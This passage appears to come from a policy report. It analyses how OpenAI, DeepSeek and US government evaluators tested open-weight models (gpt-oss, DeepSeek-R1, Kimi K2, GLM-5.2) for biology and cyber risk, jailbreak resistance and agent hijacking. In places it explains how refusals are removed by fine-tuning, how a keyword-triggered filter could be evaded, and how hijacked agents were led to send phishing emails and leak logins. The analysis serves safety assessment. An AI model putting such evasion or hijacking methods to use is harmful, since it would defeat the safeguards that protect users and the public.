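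The assumed budget is large for a model of this size. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which Mowshowitz estimates would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million at cloud rates. An attacker with the assumed budget mostly lacks OpenAI's data and know-how.

An attacker with less money might still achieve much of the biology model's improvement. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of that improvement to removing refusals and giving the model a browser, and neither obviously requires a seven-figure budget. Researchers had already removed Llama 2's safety training for $200, and OpenAI had taught gpt-oss to use a browser before any malicious training began.

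The experiments also tested a protection inside the model. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved the data it used from several biological datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction. Halving the biological data therefore had no visible effect. This is a reason to doubt that the step gave gpt-oss much protection, though it does not show that removing a topic completely would fail.

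### Biology results against o3 and human experts

OpenAI's closed model o3 was the reference point for High capability. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss that scored lower than o3 should also be below High. In OpenAI's own biology tests, Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on all the others.

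OpenAI also compared the model with human experts and with three other open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528 (an update of DeepSeek-R1), Qwen 3 Thinking from Alibaba, and Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Test | Subject | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above | Level, within noise |
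| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple choice on know-how that is hard to look up | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median), 54% | Below both | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Significantly above all three |

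ProtocolQA consists of 108 short-answer questions. Each presents a common protocol with a serious error, describes the failed result, and asks for the correction. Nineteen scientists with doctorates set the human baseline. In the model card, OpenAI calls the 54% figure the experts' consensus score, while Wallace and colleagues call it the 80th percentile, a score that four out of five experts do not exceed. These are different standards, but the model card also puts every tested model below the median expert, so the models fall short under either one.

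For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves that are not available online, then devised realistic mistakes. Twelve experts set the baseline by answering one question per protocol. Because the test is new and its answers are not online either, a model cannot do well by having seen them in training. The test also focuses on hands-on steps, which require the kind of tacit knowledge at issue in the dispute over RAND's dialogues with Llama 3.1.

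Across the four tests, the model was strong at explaining but weaker at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI treated this weakness as a main reason to place gpt-oss below High. It added that a text-only model has limited use in a laboratory, where much of the evidence is visual.

### A comparison set that changed during the tests

OpenAI initially used DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main open comparison model, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 after they came out partway through the assessment.

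The outside evidence predates that change. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four automated tests on the fine-tuned gpt-oss. On average, the model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with browsing and about the same as o3, according to Wallace and colleagues. SecureBio also set longer design tasks and probed the model by hand. OpenAI reports that SecureBio's overall finding was that the model was less reliable than o3 and gave answers with less depth, despite the similar average scores. OpenAI also cautioned that the way R1-0528 accessed the web introduced some uncertainty.

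A margin of 3 to 5 points is small for tests of this length. One of the four tests had 101 questions, and a score of 50% on it would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±10 points. The average over four tests is less noisy, but the result fits a slight lead better than a large one.

The two new models appeared after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so OpenAI ran its own comparison with gpt-oss. It found both models competitive with the fine-tuned version and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. That conclusion depends partly on comparisons that only OpenAI made, because SecureBio's tests alone would have shown gpt-oss slightly ahead of the strongest open model then available.

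OpenAI was right to add the new models, because an attacker in August 2025 could download them and leaving them out would have credited gpt-oss with capabilities that were already public. But adding models to the comparison can only help the case for release, since any lead gpt-oss has over the best other model on a given test shrinks or stays the same.

Random error adds to this effect. Suppose three rivals are equally able, and each one's score has an independent 95% margin of error of 5 points. The highest of the three scores will then be about 2 points too high on average, because picking the highest favors scores that erred upward. Comparing gpt-oss with the best rival on each test will therefore understate gpt-oss's lead by about 2 points on average, which matters when the leads are only 3 to 5 points.

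### Which way the differences in set-up push

OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training and a browser, and mostly gave the other open-weight models neither. This difference tends to raise gpt-oss's scores relative to theirs, while other features of the comparison tend to lower them.

| Feature of the comparison | Reason it matters | Effect on gpt-oss's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|
| No malicious fine-tuning of the rivals | Attackers could improve those models too | Exaggerates it |
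| Rivals mostly without a browser | Browsing raises scores in biology | Exaggerates it |
| Jailbreak prompts (wording that gets around refusals) for rivals that refused | The prompts may fail or make answers worse | Probably exaggerates it |
| Limited fine-tuning of gpt-oss | Better data and tools might raise its scores | Understates it |
| Comparison by test scores alone | gpt-oss is smaller and cheaper to run | Leaves out a practical advantage |

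OpenAI compared a version of gpt-oss that had extra training and a browser with rival models that had neither. Wallace and colleagues reason that if a rival comes close under these conditions, an improved version of it should come at least as close. This reasoning is sound for the tests where the scores were close, and there the rivals' disadvantage makes OpenAI's finding of little added risk more convincing.

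OpenAI's researchers also compared the rivals with the released gpt-oss without browsing, which was a more equal comparison. On most tests, another open model scored at or near its level. These scores measure the models' starting capabilities, but not how capable an attacker could make each one. An attacker may get more from the same budget with gpt-oss, which uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, compared with 37 billion for DeepSeek-R1. Mowshowitz also noted the difference in cost and speed, but was unsure whether it matters to someone planning an attack. The researchers list ease of fine-tuning among the factors they left out.

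The handicap on the rivals does not affect the assessment of whether gpt-oss could reach High capability. That assessment could understate the risk if OpenAI's researchers got less out of the model than a determined attacker would. They acknowledge that they used simple tools and that their specialist data were limited, with no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software. They also did not try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, which they think might help more than training by reward did. They did try having the model answer many times and taking the most common answer, but this brought no improvement.

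Wallace and colleagues say their tests underestimate how dangerous the rival models could become at worst, so the baseline against which gpt-oss adds little may be more dangerous than the scores indicate. They therefore tell developers to consider absolute risk too, in case a series of small advances brings open models to High capability.

OpenAI tested a version of o3 that does not refuse, as a stand-in for what attackers could get by tricking the public version. This is the right choice for judging capability, but it overstates what is already available, because users of the public version face refusals and monitoring that some attackers will not get past. Gpt-oss could help those attackers more than o3 does, despite being less capable.

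An outside reviewer suggested counting a closed model's refusals as zeros. OpenAI declined because most of its tests use harmless questions as stand-ins for harmful ones, and closed models had not refused them, so the change would have revealed little. That reasoning is fair for those tests, but it also means they cannot measure how much protection a closed model's safeguards provide. This limitation does not affect OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk, which compares gpt-oss with other open models.

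### The lead on TroubleshootingBench

Both the fine-tuned and the original gpt-oss scored significantly higher than all three open rivals on TroubleshootingBench. With 52 questions, a difference of a point or two would rarely be statistically significant, so the lead was probably larger than that. Browsing may account for some of the lead, and fine-tuning the rivals might have closed it, but OpenAI's results cannot confirm either possibility.

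Wallace and colleagues concluded from their tests overall that gpt-oss represents "minimal marginal risk" over existing open models. Three of the four tests in the table support this conclusion, which gives little weight to the exception. But the number of tests matters less than which skills limit an attacker. If novices can already get good explanations from any open model and mostly fail when an experiment goes wrong, better troubleshooting would matter more than equal scores elsewhere. For example, if an attacker must get through several stages, and the new model raises the chance of passing the hardest one from 20% to 30%, the chance of completing the whole sequence rises by half, even if nothing changes at the other stages.

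There are good reasons not to overstate the lead. Gpt-oss still scored below o3 and the expert baseline on this test, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that better answers do not translate directly into completed work. In the body of the paper, the researchers acknowledge that gpt-oss may contribute "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities", which fits the evidence better than "minimal". Mowshowitz was more skeptical and thought that one of OpenAI's charts showed "a potentially substantial jump", while other tests showed smaller ones.

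### Cybersecurity results

In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3. Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI had again cited Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, but Wallace and colleagues reported no cybersecurity results for either model. The tests therefore show how capable gpt-oss was, but not whether it was better at hacking than the open models already available.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden string of text. It kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The trained model scored slightly higher on these than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI reported that the trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3. Further training on successful solutions, and letting the model choose among several next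 steps, added no more than 4 points.

A second set of tests used five simulated networks, where the model had to chain several steps into a complete attack. Every model scored 0% without help. The researchers expected that a human professional could solve all five. OpenAI's model card reports that no model solved any scenario even with hints, whereas the wording of OpenAI's paper implies some success.

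These results are good evidence that gpt-oss could not run a complete attack on its own in August 2025 with the tools OpenAI gave it, but the ways it failed are a reason for caution about later versions. It failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches, not because it lacked hacking knowledge. Better supporting software might correct some of these habits, and the researchers cite earlier work in which systems that divide a task among several agents did better.

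Repeated attempts could also make up for the model's limited skill. The researchers estimated that it would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it could try each one 367 times. A well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code on a private machine, but the researchers think that needing so many on a live system would deter anyone trying to avoid detection. The estimate extends a fitted curve well beyond the measured range, so it is only a rough indication of scale.

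### What the outside reviewers examined

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models), and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the data, and had an hour to question the researchers. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent.

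In response to the review, OpenAI added training data on finding errors in protocols, updated an old virology test, and created a new troubleshooting test, evidently TroubleshootingBench, from material that is not online. Without the review's recommendation, OpenAI's main set of biology tests would have shown no clear lead for gpt-oss over rival open models.

OpenAI also listed the three urgent recommendations it rejected. One concerned counting refusals as zeros. Reviewers also asked OpenAI to use the best of several attempts in all its evaluations, and to stop using ProtocolQA when judging High capability because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that partial experiments suggested repeated attempts would add little, and that dropping ProtocolQA would leave a major gap.

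METR's published account shows that its review was narrow. OpenAI accepted recommendations only if they concerned catastrophic risk and the company could carry them out in 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. The fine-tuning results METR initially saw came from o4-mini, and OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss after receiving the advice.

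OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker also limited the tests. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the weights, which others could build on. OpenAI's threat model excludes this case, and OpenAI did not ask METR to consider actors with larger resources.

METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It reports that OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight. More importantly, METR considered five of the six urgent recommendations implemented and the other partly addressed.

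METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says this did not alter its conclusions, but that it made one material change at OpenAI's request. Its discussion of OpenAI's criteria for High capability had included a passage on how the published paper differed from an earlier draft, and METR removed that passage. Outsiders can therefore read METR's judgment on the criteria but not all the evidence behind it.

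Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, praised the company for fine-tuning the model, getting useful outside feedback and disclosing which advice it had followed. David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk, thought OpenAI had acted about as responsibly as possible but called that "a very low bar". OpenAI's assessment is much easier to criticize in detail than the documentation for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, because the company published the advice it rejected along with the results.

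### Thresholds that OpenAI did not publish

METR considered one recommendation only partly addressed: that OpenAI state clear criteria for High capability and justify them. OpenAI had not said, for example, which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. It first answered that it decides through a "holistic process" based on test results, threat models and available safeguards. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

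How much the comparison with o3 can prove depends on where the threshold for High capability lies. According to METR, o3 had exceeded the expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. If exceeding most expert baselines is enough, o3 counts as High, and a fine-tuned gpt-oss with similar scores might too. OpenAI evidently sets the threshold higher, and o3's score below the experts on TroubleshootingBench gives some support for that. However, three weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry, so the threshold cannot have been far above o3. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz cites, estimated a chance of about 25% that gpt-oss would turn out in hindsight to have been High.

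OpenAI's other question, whether gpt-oss would "significantly advance" open models in biology, has the same weakness, because OpenAI did not publish how large an advance would count as significant. It could have named the largest acceptable lead over the best open rival and run the equivalence test that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. The lead on TroubleshootingBench would have been the hardest to keep within that limit. Without a stated limit, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a different answer would have stopped the release, which was Mowshowitz's condition.

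Mowshowitz called the release "a huge mistake", mainly because he expected other companies, especially Chinese ones, to train their own models on gpt-oss's outputs and its unfiltered written reasoning. He was mostly concerned about competition between countries. But if his prediction was right, the release would also make later open models more capable, which a comparison with the models available in August 2025 cannot measure.

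Wallace and colleagues originally wrote that their results had contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. In their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, they write instead that the results led them to believe that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". That is a claim about harm, but the tests measured capability. The claim would follow directly if gpt-oss added nothing to what attackers could already do, but the researchers found that it may add a little in biology. They estimate neither the number of attempted attacks nor the share that existing defenses would stop, though they end the paper by calling for investment in society's resilience.

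## Safeguards left to whoever runs the model: DeepSeek-R1 and less documented releases

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss assumed an attacker who would remove the model's safeguards. DeepSeek's published safety work on R1 gives most attention to a filter outside the model, which the company runs on its own hosted service. DeepSeek reported large gains from this filter, which does not come with the downloadable weights, and advised other companies that host R1 to build a similar one.

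### What DeepSeek published in January and September 2025

When it released R1 in January 2025, DeepSeek announced that the model performed "on par with OpenAI-o1" and listed prices for its API. It also released six smaller models distilled from R1, which it had trained on R1's outputs. It put everything under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell the models. The announcement contains nothing about safety tests, filters or misuse.

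DeepSeek published a revised account of R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), in *Nature* that September. DeepSeek added detail about the training data and about safety in response to reviewers' comments, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). In the safety report in the article's supplement, DeepSeek acknowledges that open release brings a risk of misuse, describes its filter, and gives test results with and without the filter.

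By then people had downloaded R1 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face 10.9 million times. Companies that had already built services on it had chosen their safeguards without these results.

### How the risk control system works

DeepSeek calls its filter a risk control system. It works in two stages:

1. After each exchange, the system compares the user's message with a fixed list of keywords related to safety and ethics. A match flags the conversation as potentially unsafe.
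2. The system sends the flagged conversation, with a page of instructions, to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model. V3 checks the answer against eleven standards and lists any that it violates. The system then decides whether to retract the exchange.

DeepSeek published the instructions in full, but not the keyword list. One of the eleven standards covers advice on making weapons, drugs and controlled biochemicals, along with hacking and fraud. Others cover profanity, local laws and policies, lottery predictions, and false promises to sign contracts or send emails. The system moderates a public chat service, and preventing dangerous misuse is only one of its purposes.

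V3 reviews only the conversations that the keywords flag, which saves money but means the system misses unsafe answers in all the others. If the keywords flag 70% of the conversations that contain an unsafe answer, the system can stop at most 70% of those answers, even if V3 recognizes every one it reviews. DeepSeek reported the combined effect of the two stages, but not how much each stage catches.

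### Effect on unsafe answers and refusals

DeepSeek wrote 20 test questions in Chinese for each of 28 subjects, including religious discrimination, cybercrime and marriage ethics, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o then labeled each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. Its labels matched human labels more than 95% of the time on a sample that people also checked.

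For a second test, DeepSeek randomly combined these questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates. In the table below, the share of safe answers is 100% minus the sum of the two rates DeepSeek reported.

| Test of R1 | Unsafe | Refused | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions, no filter | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| Plain questions, with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
| Jailbreak prompts, no filter | 85.9% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
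| Jailbreak prompts, with filter | 4.3% | 87.3% | 8.4% |

The filter cut unsafe answers by about two-thirds on plain questions and by 95% on jailbreak prompts. With the filter, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts than to plain questions. One likely reason is that a jailbreak template adds a lot of text to the question, which makes a keyword match more likely. The first of the eleven standards also includes an instruction for V3 to watch for jailbreaks and role-playing. However, DeepSeek gave GPT-4o different labeling instructions for the jailbreak test, so comparisons between the plain and jailbreak rows are only approximate.

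Most of the improvement came from refusals. On plain questions, the refusal rate rose by 21.7 percentage points, while the unsafe rate fell by 16.7 and the rate of safe answers fell by 5. On balance, nearly a quarter of the additional refusals replaced answers that GPT-4o would have rated safe. DeepSeek prefers a safe answer to a refusal because the answer can warn the user about risks.

DeepSeek's scoring rewards refusals generously. When DeepSeek repeated the test in 50 languages, it gave 5 points for a safe answer, 4 for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer, so a system that refused every question would score 80%. R1 scored 74.2% without the filter and 85.9% with it. Because all the questions concern sensitive subjects, the results don't show how often the filter blocks ordinary requests, which a company would want to know before adopting a similar one.

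### Comparison with other companies' models

DeepSeek ran the same tests on four models from other companies. Its results for those models include whatever external filters their makers used.

| Model | Unsafe, plain questions | Unsafe, jailbreak prompts | Refused, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
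| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

R1 with the filter is the fair comparison for someone choosing between hosted services, and it does well on plain questions, where DeepSeek put it in the same tier as Claude and o1. DeepSeek put R1 without the filter, which is the version people can download, in the bottom tier with GPT-4o, among the "relatively unsafe models".

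Some of DeepSeek's conclusions hold only for the hosted version. For example, it wrote that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behavior. R1 gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of those questions with the filter and 28.9% without it, the highest rate of any model in the comparison. The category covers gambling and cults as well as violence, cybercrime and threats to national security.

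In its safety report, DeepSeek attributes open models' weakness against jailbreaks to the lack of a filter in copies that people run themselves. The missing filter explains only part of R1's rate of unsafe answers, because DeepSeek-V3, also an open model, gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of jailbreak prompts without a filter, less than half of R1's rate. R1 and V3 share the same base model, so the gap must come from the training each received afterward. R1's later training also made it a much better programmer, with a rating of 2029 on the competition site Codeforces against 1134 for V3.

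R1 scored between 94.8% and 97.5% on five of the six public benchmarks that DeepSeek used, close to the other companies' models. On the sixth, HarmBench, it scored 89.3% with the filter and 35.0% without. DeepSeek attributed the low score to R1 reproducing copyrighted material such as song lyrics. But copyright is one of four areas that DeepSeek lists for HarmBench, and copyright questions would have to make up about two-thirds of the test to account for the 65% failure rate on their own. DeepSeek published no breakdown by area.

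R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. When DeepSeek hid the reasoning and scored only the final answer, the unfiltered HarmBench score rose from 35.0% to 58.0%, so in many cases the reasoning contained unsafe material that the answer left out. Anyone who runs the weights can read this reasoning, which a hosted service could hide.

### Why the recommendation does not cover private use

DeepSeek recommended that developers who build services on R1 add a similar risk control system, with standards adapted to their needs. This is sensible advice for a company with customers and a reputation to protect, especially given the test results.

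Someone who wants harmful answers from R1 has no reason to add the filter, or any other safeguard left to the deployer, so the unfiltered rows in the tables apply to them. Harmful answers could be more frequent than those rows show if that person also trains the weights further to remove refusals. In its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) wrote that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

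The full R1 is hard to run at home because its 671 billion parameters take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each. The distilled version with 32 billion parameters needs only about 32 gigabytes at the same precision, and DeepSeek's model card gives a one-line command that starts it as a service. The safety report has results for R1 and V3 but not for the distilled models, which private users can run most easily.

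Model size is also a problem for small companies that want to follow the advice. To reproduce DeepSeek's system, a company that runs the 32-billion-parameter model would need access to a reviewing model about 21 times as large and have to write its own keyword list. A smaller reviewer would cost less, but DeepSeek's results don't measure how well it would work.

The filter's effect on misuse depends on how many people use R1 through filtered services. Suppose 90% of jailbreak attempts go through filtered services and 10% through unfiltered copies. At DeepSeek's rates, about 12.5% of all attempts would produce an unsafe answer, compared with 85.9% if nobody used a filter. More than two-thirds of those unsafe answers would come from the unfiltered copies. If blocked users switched to unfiltered copies until these received half of all attempts, the overall rate would rise to about 45%.

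DeepSeek did not estimate how many companies would add a filter or how many users would switch to an unfiltered version. Many casual users probably would not. People planning serious harm have the strongest reason to switch, so safeguards added by deployers are likely to reduce common, low-effort misuse more than the rare attacks that dominate the debate over open weights.

### What Meta and OpenAI offered deployers

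Companies that host Llama 3.1 could download Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for screening prompts and responses, but companies that host R1 had to design their own system from DeepSeek's description. People who run either model privately can leave the filter out.

OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its gpt-oss model card that, in some contexts, developers and enterprises "will need to implement extra safeguards" to match the protections in its own API and products. It called the document a model card instead of a system card because other people would build and maintain the systems around the model and make their own decisions about safety.

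OpenAI used malicious fine-tuning to judge what attackers could do, and relied on deployers' safeguards to protect ordinary products. DeepSeek published detailed evidence on protecting ordinary products with such safeguards, but no comparable test of what attackers could do.

### What DeepSeek's safety report did not measure

All of DeepSeek's published safety results describe how R1 responds to sensitive requests. They are useful for comparing refusals and filters, but they leave out most of the information needed to decide whether to publish weights.

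The DeepSeek-R1 report does not test whether R1 can help someone make a weapon or break into a computer system. Its test set includes 40 questions on cybercrime, but GPT-4o judged whether the answers met safety standards, not whether the instructions would work. An unsafe answer full of errors therefore counts the same as a working attack. R1's scores in programming and science suggest that it might be useful to an attacker, but they don't measure how useful.

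DeepSeek also did not report trying to make R1 more dangerous by fine-tuning it, even though its January announcement welcomed further training on R1's outputs. If fine-tuning removes R1's refusals as it did gpt-oss's, the difference between R1's 25.2% unsafe rate and Claude's 10.7% does not matter to an attacker who can retrain the weights.

The report also does not estimate how much harm R1 made possible beyond what existing models already allowed, or discuss defenses in wider society. It compares how often models refuse, but refusal rates alone do not show how much harm a model adds. That also depends on whether the model is more capable than existing ones and whether an attacker can retrain it.

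The question of added harm mattered more for R1 than for many releases. Google could argue that Gemma was weaker than models already in circulation. DeepSeek, however, presented R1 as the equal of OpenAI's best reasoning model, and called it "a huge milestone" that an openly licensed model had matched closed ones in Chatbot Arena. If R1 was more capable than earlier open models in general, DeepSeek could not assume that it was no more capable in hazardous areas. The company may have run tests that it did not publish, but outsiders cannot evaluate them.

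### Peer review and a published critique

Peer review improved the public record. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American that without a norm of publishing much of this process, outsiders would struggle to tell whether such systems pose risks. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said other companies should do the same.

But the review concerned a scientific paper about how to train a reasoning model. The additions it prompted came eight months after the weights were public, too late to delay the release or attach conditions to it. At that stage, a reviewer of an open-weight model can improve the documentation and help companies decide how to deploy the model.

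An AI governance researcher examined the paper and its supplement in a commentary for the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, and described that work in the blog post *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* (2026). In the post, the researcher calls the safety evaluation "very thorough" but objects that it is all static testing, which cannot show how malicious users would attack the model in practice. The commentary's abstract is harsher, listing "limited safety evaluations" among the paper's shortcomings.

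DeepSeek tested R1 with more than two thousand jailbreak templates, but it drew them up in advance and reported no test in which an attacker could study the filter and adjust. Such an attacker might avoid the filter's keywords, or write text meant to mislead V3 when it reviews the conversation. The second approach is worth testing because V3 is vulnerable to jailbreaks when it answers users. The 4.3% unsafe rate shows how the filter performed against a fixed set of attacks, and a persistent attacker might do better.

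The critic also faulted the paper for leaving open who is responsible when the model produces harmful content. This is a practical problem because the release depends on deployers for safeguards. DeepSeek recommended a filter, but the MIT License does not require one.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek models

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department, tested three DeepSeek models in 2025: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. It announced the results on September 30, two weeks after the *Nature* paper, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025).

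R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

The announcement is openly partisan. It presents the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that American AI dominates. That is a reason to want independent confirmation, and DeepSeek's own test provides some on jailbreaking. In that test, R1 without the filter gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of jailbreak prompts. The two tests used different versions of R1 and different prompts, so the exact rates are not comparable, but the model usually complied in both.

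NIST's announcement gives only a combined rate for the US models, and gpt-oss is the only one of them with public weights. The low combined rate does not show that the US models' safeguards would survive publication. If gpt-oss resisted the technique about as well as the others, developers can make an open-weight model much harder to jailbreak than R1. That resistance would help companies that deploy the model as published but would not protect against fine-tuning.

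CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions that divert an AI agent from its user's task. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as email, to carry out tasks. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on leading US models. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

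Deployer safeguards are more likely to work against hijacking than against deliberate misuse, because the person running the agent is the victim and wants the protection. But DeepSeek's risk control system would probably provide little, so a company that followed DeepSeek's recommendation exactly could still leave its agents exposed. As DeepSeek describes it, the keyword stage examines the user's message. In a hijacking, that message can be an innocent request to summarize the day's email, while the harmful instruction is inside one of the emails.

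NIST's evaluation adds some evidence on capability, which DeepSeek's safety report lacks. The gaps between US and DeepSeek models were widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's strongest. This suggests that DeepSeek's models were not the most capable hacking tools in September 2025. The evaluation does not show how much R1 added in January, which would require a comparison with the open models available then.

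### Government tests of later open-weight models

CAISI has since tested other Chinese open-weight models, including Kimi K2 Thinking, a later version of the Kimi K2 model that OpenAI had compared with gpt-oss. On cyber and software engineering tasks that require a model to work as an agent, CAISI placed it below leading US models, including older ones such as GPT-5 and Opus 4. But CAISI also found that it improved on the best previous open-weight models. A developer that wanted to claim its model added little cybersecurity risk would need a comparison with earlier open-weight models, which OpenAI had made for gpt-oss only in biology.

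CAISI also found that a month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face as R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. Low adoption limits how many people will try to misuse a model soon after release, but the weights remain available to anyone later.

GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the US models did, but CAISI judged it potentially more robust against jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. The robustness finding could help a company choose a model for a customer service agent. For Z.ai's decision to publish the weights, it would be more relevant to know how much the model can help with biology once someone has removed its refusals.

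## Defenses in the wider society: which were relied on, and whether this was said

Anyone who runs DeepSeek-R1 or another open-weight model on a private machine can leave out any filter and train away the refusals. Researchers are trying to build models that resist such retraining, with limited success so far. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even when a model withstands thousands of training steps, an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to run that many. Once the safeguards are removed, the remaining obstacles are outside the model, such as a supplier who refuses an order or an administrator who notices an intrusion.

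Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI wrote little about these societal defenses when they released Llama 3.1, R1 and gpt-oss. But Meta's and OpenAI's conclusions depend on the defenses in places, which is easy to miss.

### What the companies wrote

The table below sorts each company's treatment of a defense into one of four categories:

- Supported: the company names the defense and gives evidence that it works.
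- Named only: the company appeals to the defense without evidence of its strength.
- Implicit in a test: a test result depends on how strong the defense is, but the company does not report what strength it assumed.
- Absent: the defense plays no visible part in the assessment.

| Societal defense | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on weapons materials | Implicit in a test | Absent | Possibly implicit in a test |
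| Detection of people planning a physical attack | Implicit in a test | Absent | Absent |
| Monitoring of computer networks | Absent | Absent | Named only |
| Other cyber defenses, such as software updates | Absent | Absent | Named only |
| Outbreak detection and medical care | Absent | Absent | Absent, though OpenAI urges future investment |

No entry is classed as "Supported". The sorting is an interpretation of the companies' publications, not a reviewer's finding. Kapoor and colleagues scored seven earlier studies on how they treated defenses, but that was before any of these three releases.

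DeepSeek published no tests of dangerous capabilities, so it has no such results that could depend on unstated assumptions about society's defenses. It also offered no argument that releasing R1 was justified because suppliers or police would stop attackers.

A company would not need to account for defenses if its model gave attackers nothing new, but none of the three companies showed that this was true of its model. Where an entry is "Absent", the company's staff may still have discussed the defense privately.

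### Material controls and detection in Meta's scores

Meta's weapons scenarios covered acquiring a chemical or biological agent, producing it, turning it into a weapon, and delivering it. The plans had to deal with restricted materials, and specialists rated how likely the plans were to avoid detection and succeed.

Any such rating depends on the specialist's view of the controls. A specialist who believes that suppliers check nearly every order will give a lower rating to a plan that depends on placing an order than one who thinks the checks are lax. Meta did not report which country's rules the specialists had in mind or how strictly they thought those rules were enforced.

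Their view could have affected the main result. In a hypothetical example, a model doubles the chance that a plan would work technically, from 20% to 40%, and the specialist then adjusts the estimate for controls.

| Specialist's assumption | Success without the model | Success with the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls stop 95% of workable plans | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| Controls stop 50% of workable plans | 10% | 20% | 10 points |

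The model helps equally in both rows, but a gap of one percentage point could more easily go undetected on a rating scale than a gap of ten. The stricter the controls the specialists assumed, the more likely the study was to find no significant uplift in the probability of success.

If controls stop 95% of workable plans, a small difference is correct, because little extra harm would follow. The low risk would then be due mainly to the controls, and would hold only where they apply and for as long as governments and suppliers maintain them. Meta, however, attributed the result to the model, which it said gave no significant uplift.

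Two features of the study limit this concern. The specialists also rated scientific accuracy and detail, which do not depend on controls, so better science could still have raised a team's overall score. The same specialists rated both groups of teams, so a mistaken view of the controls would not have directly favored either group. However, Meta did not publish the science ratings separately, so readers cannot check whether they improved.

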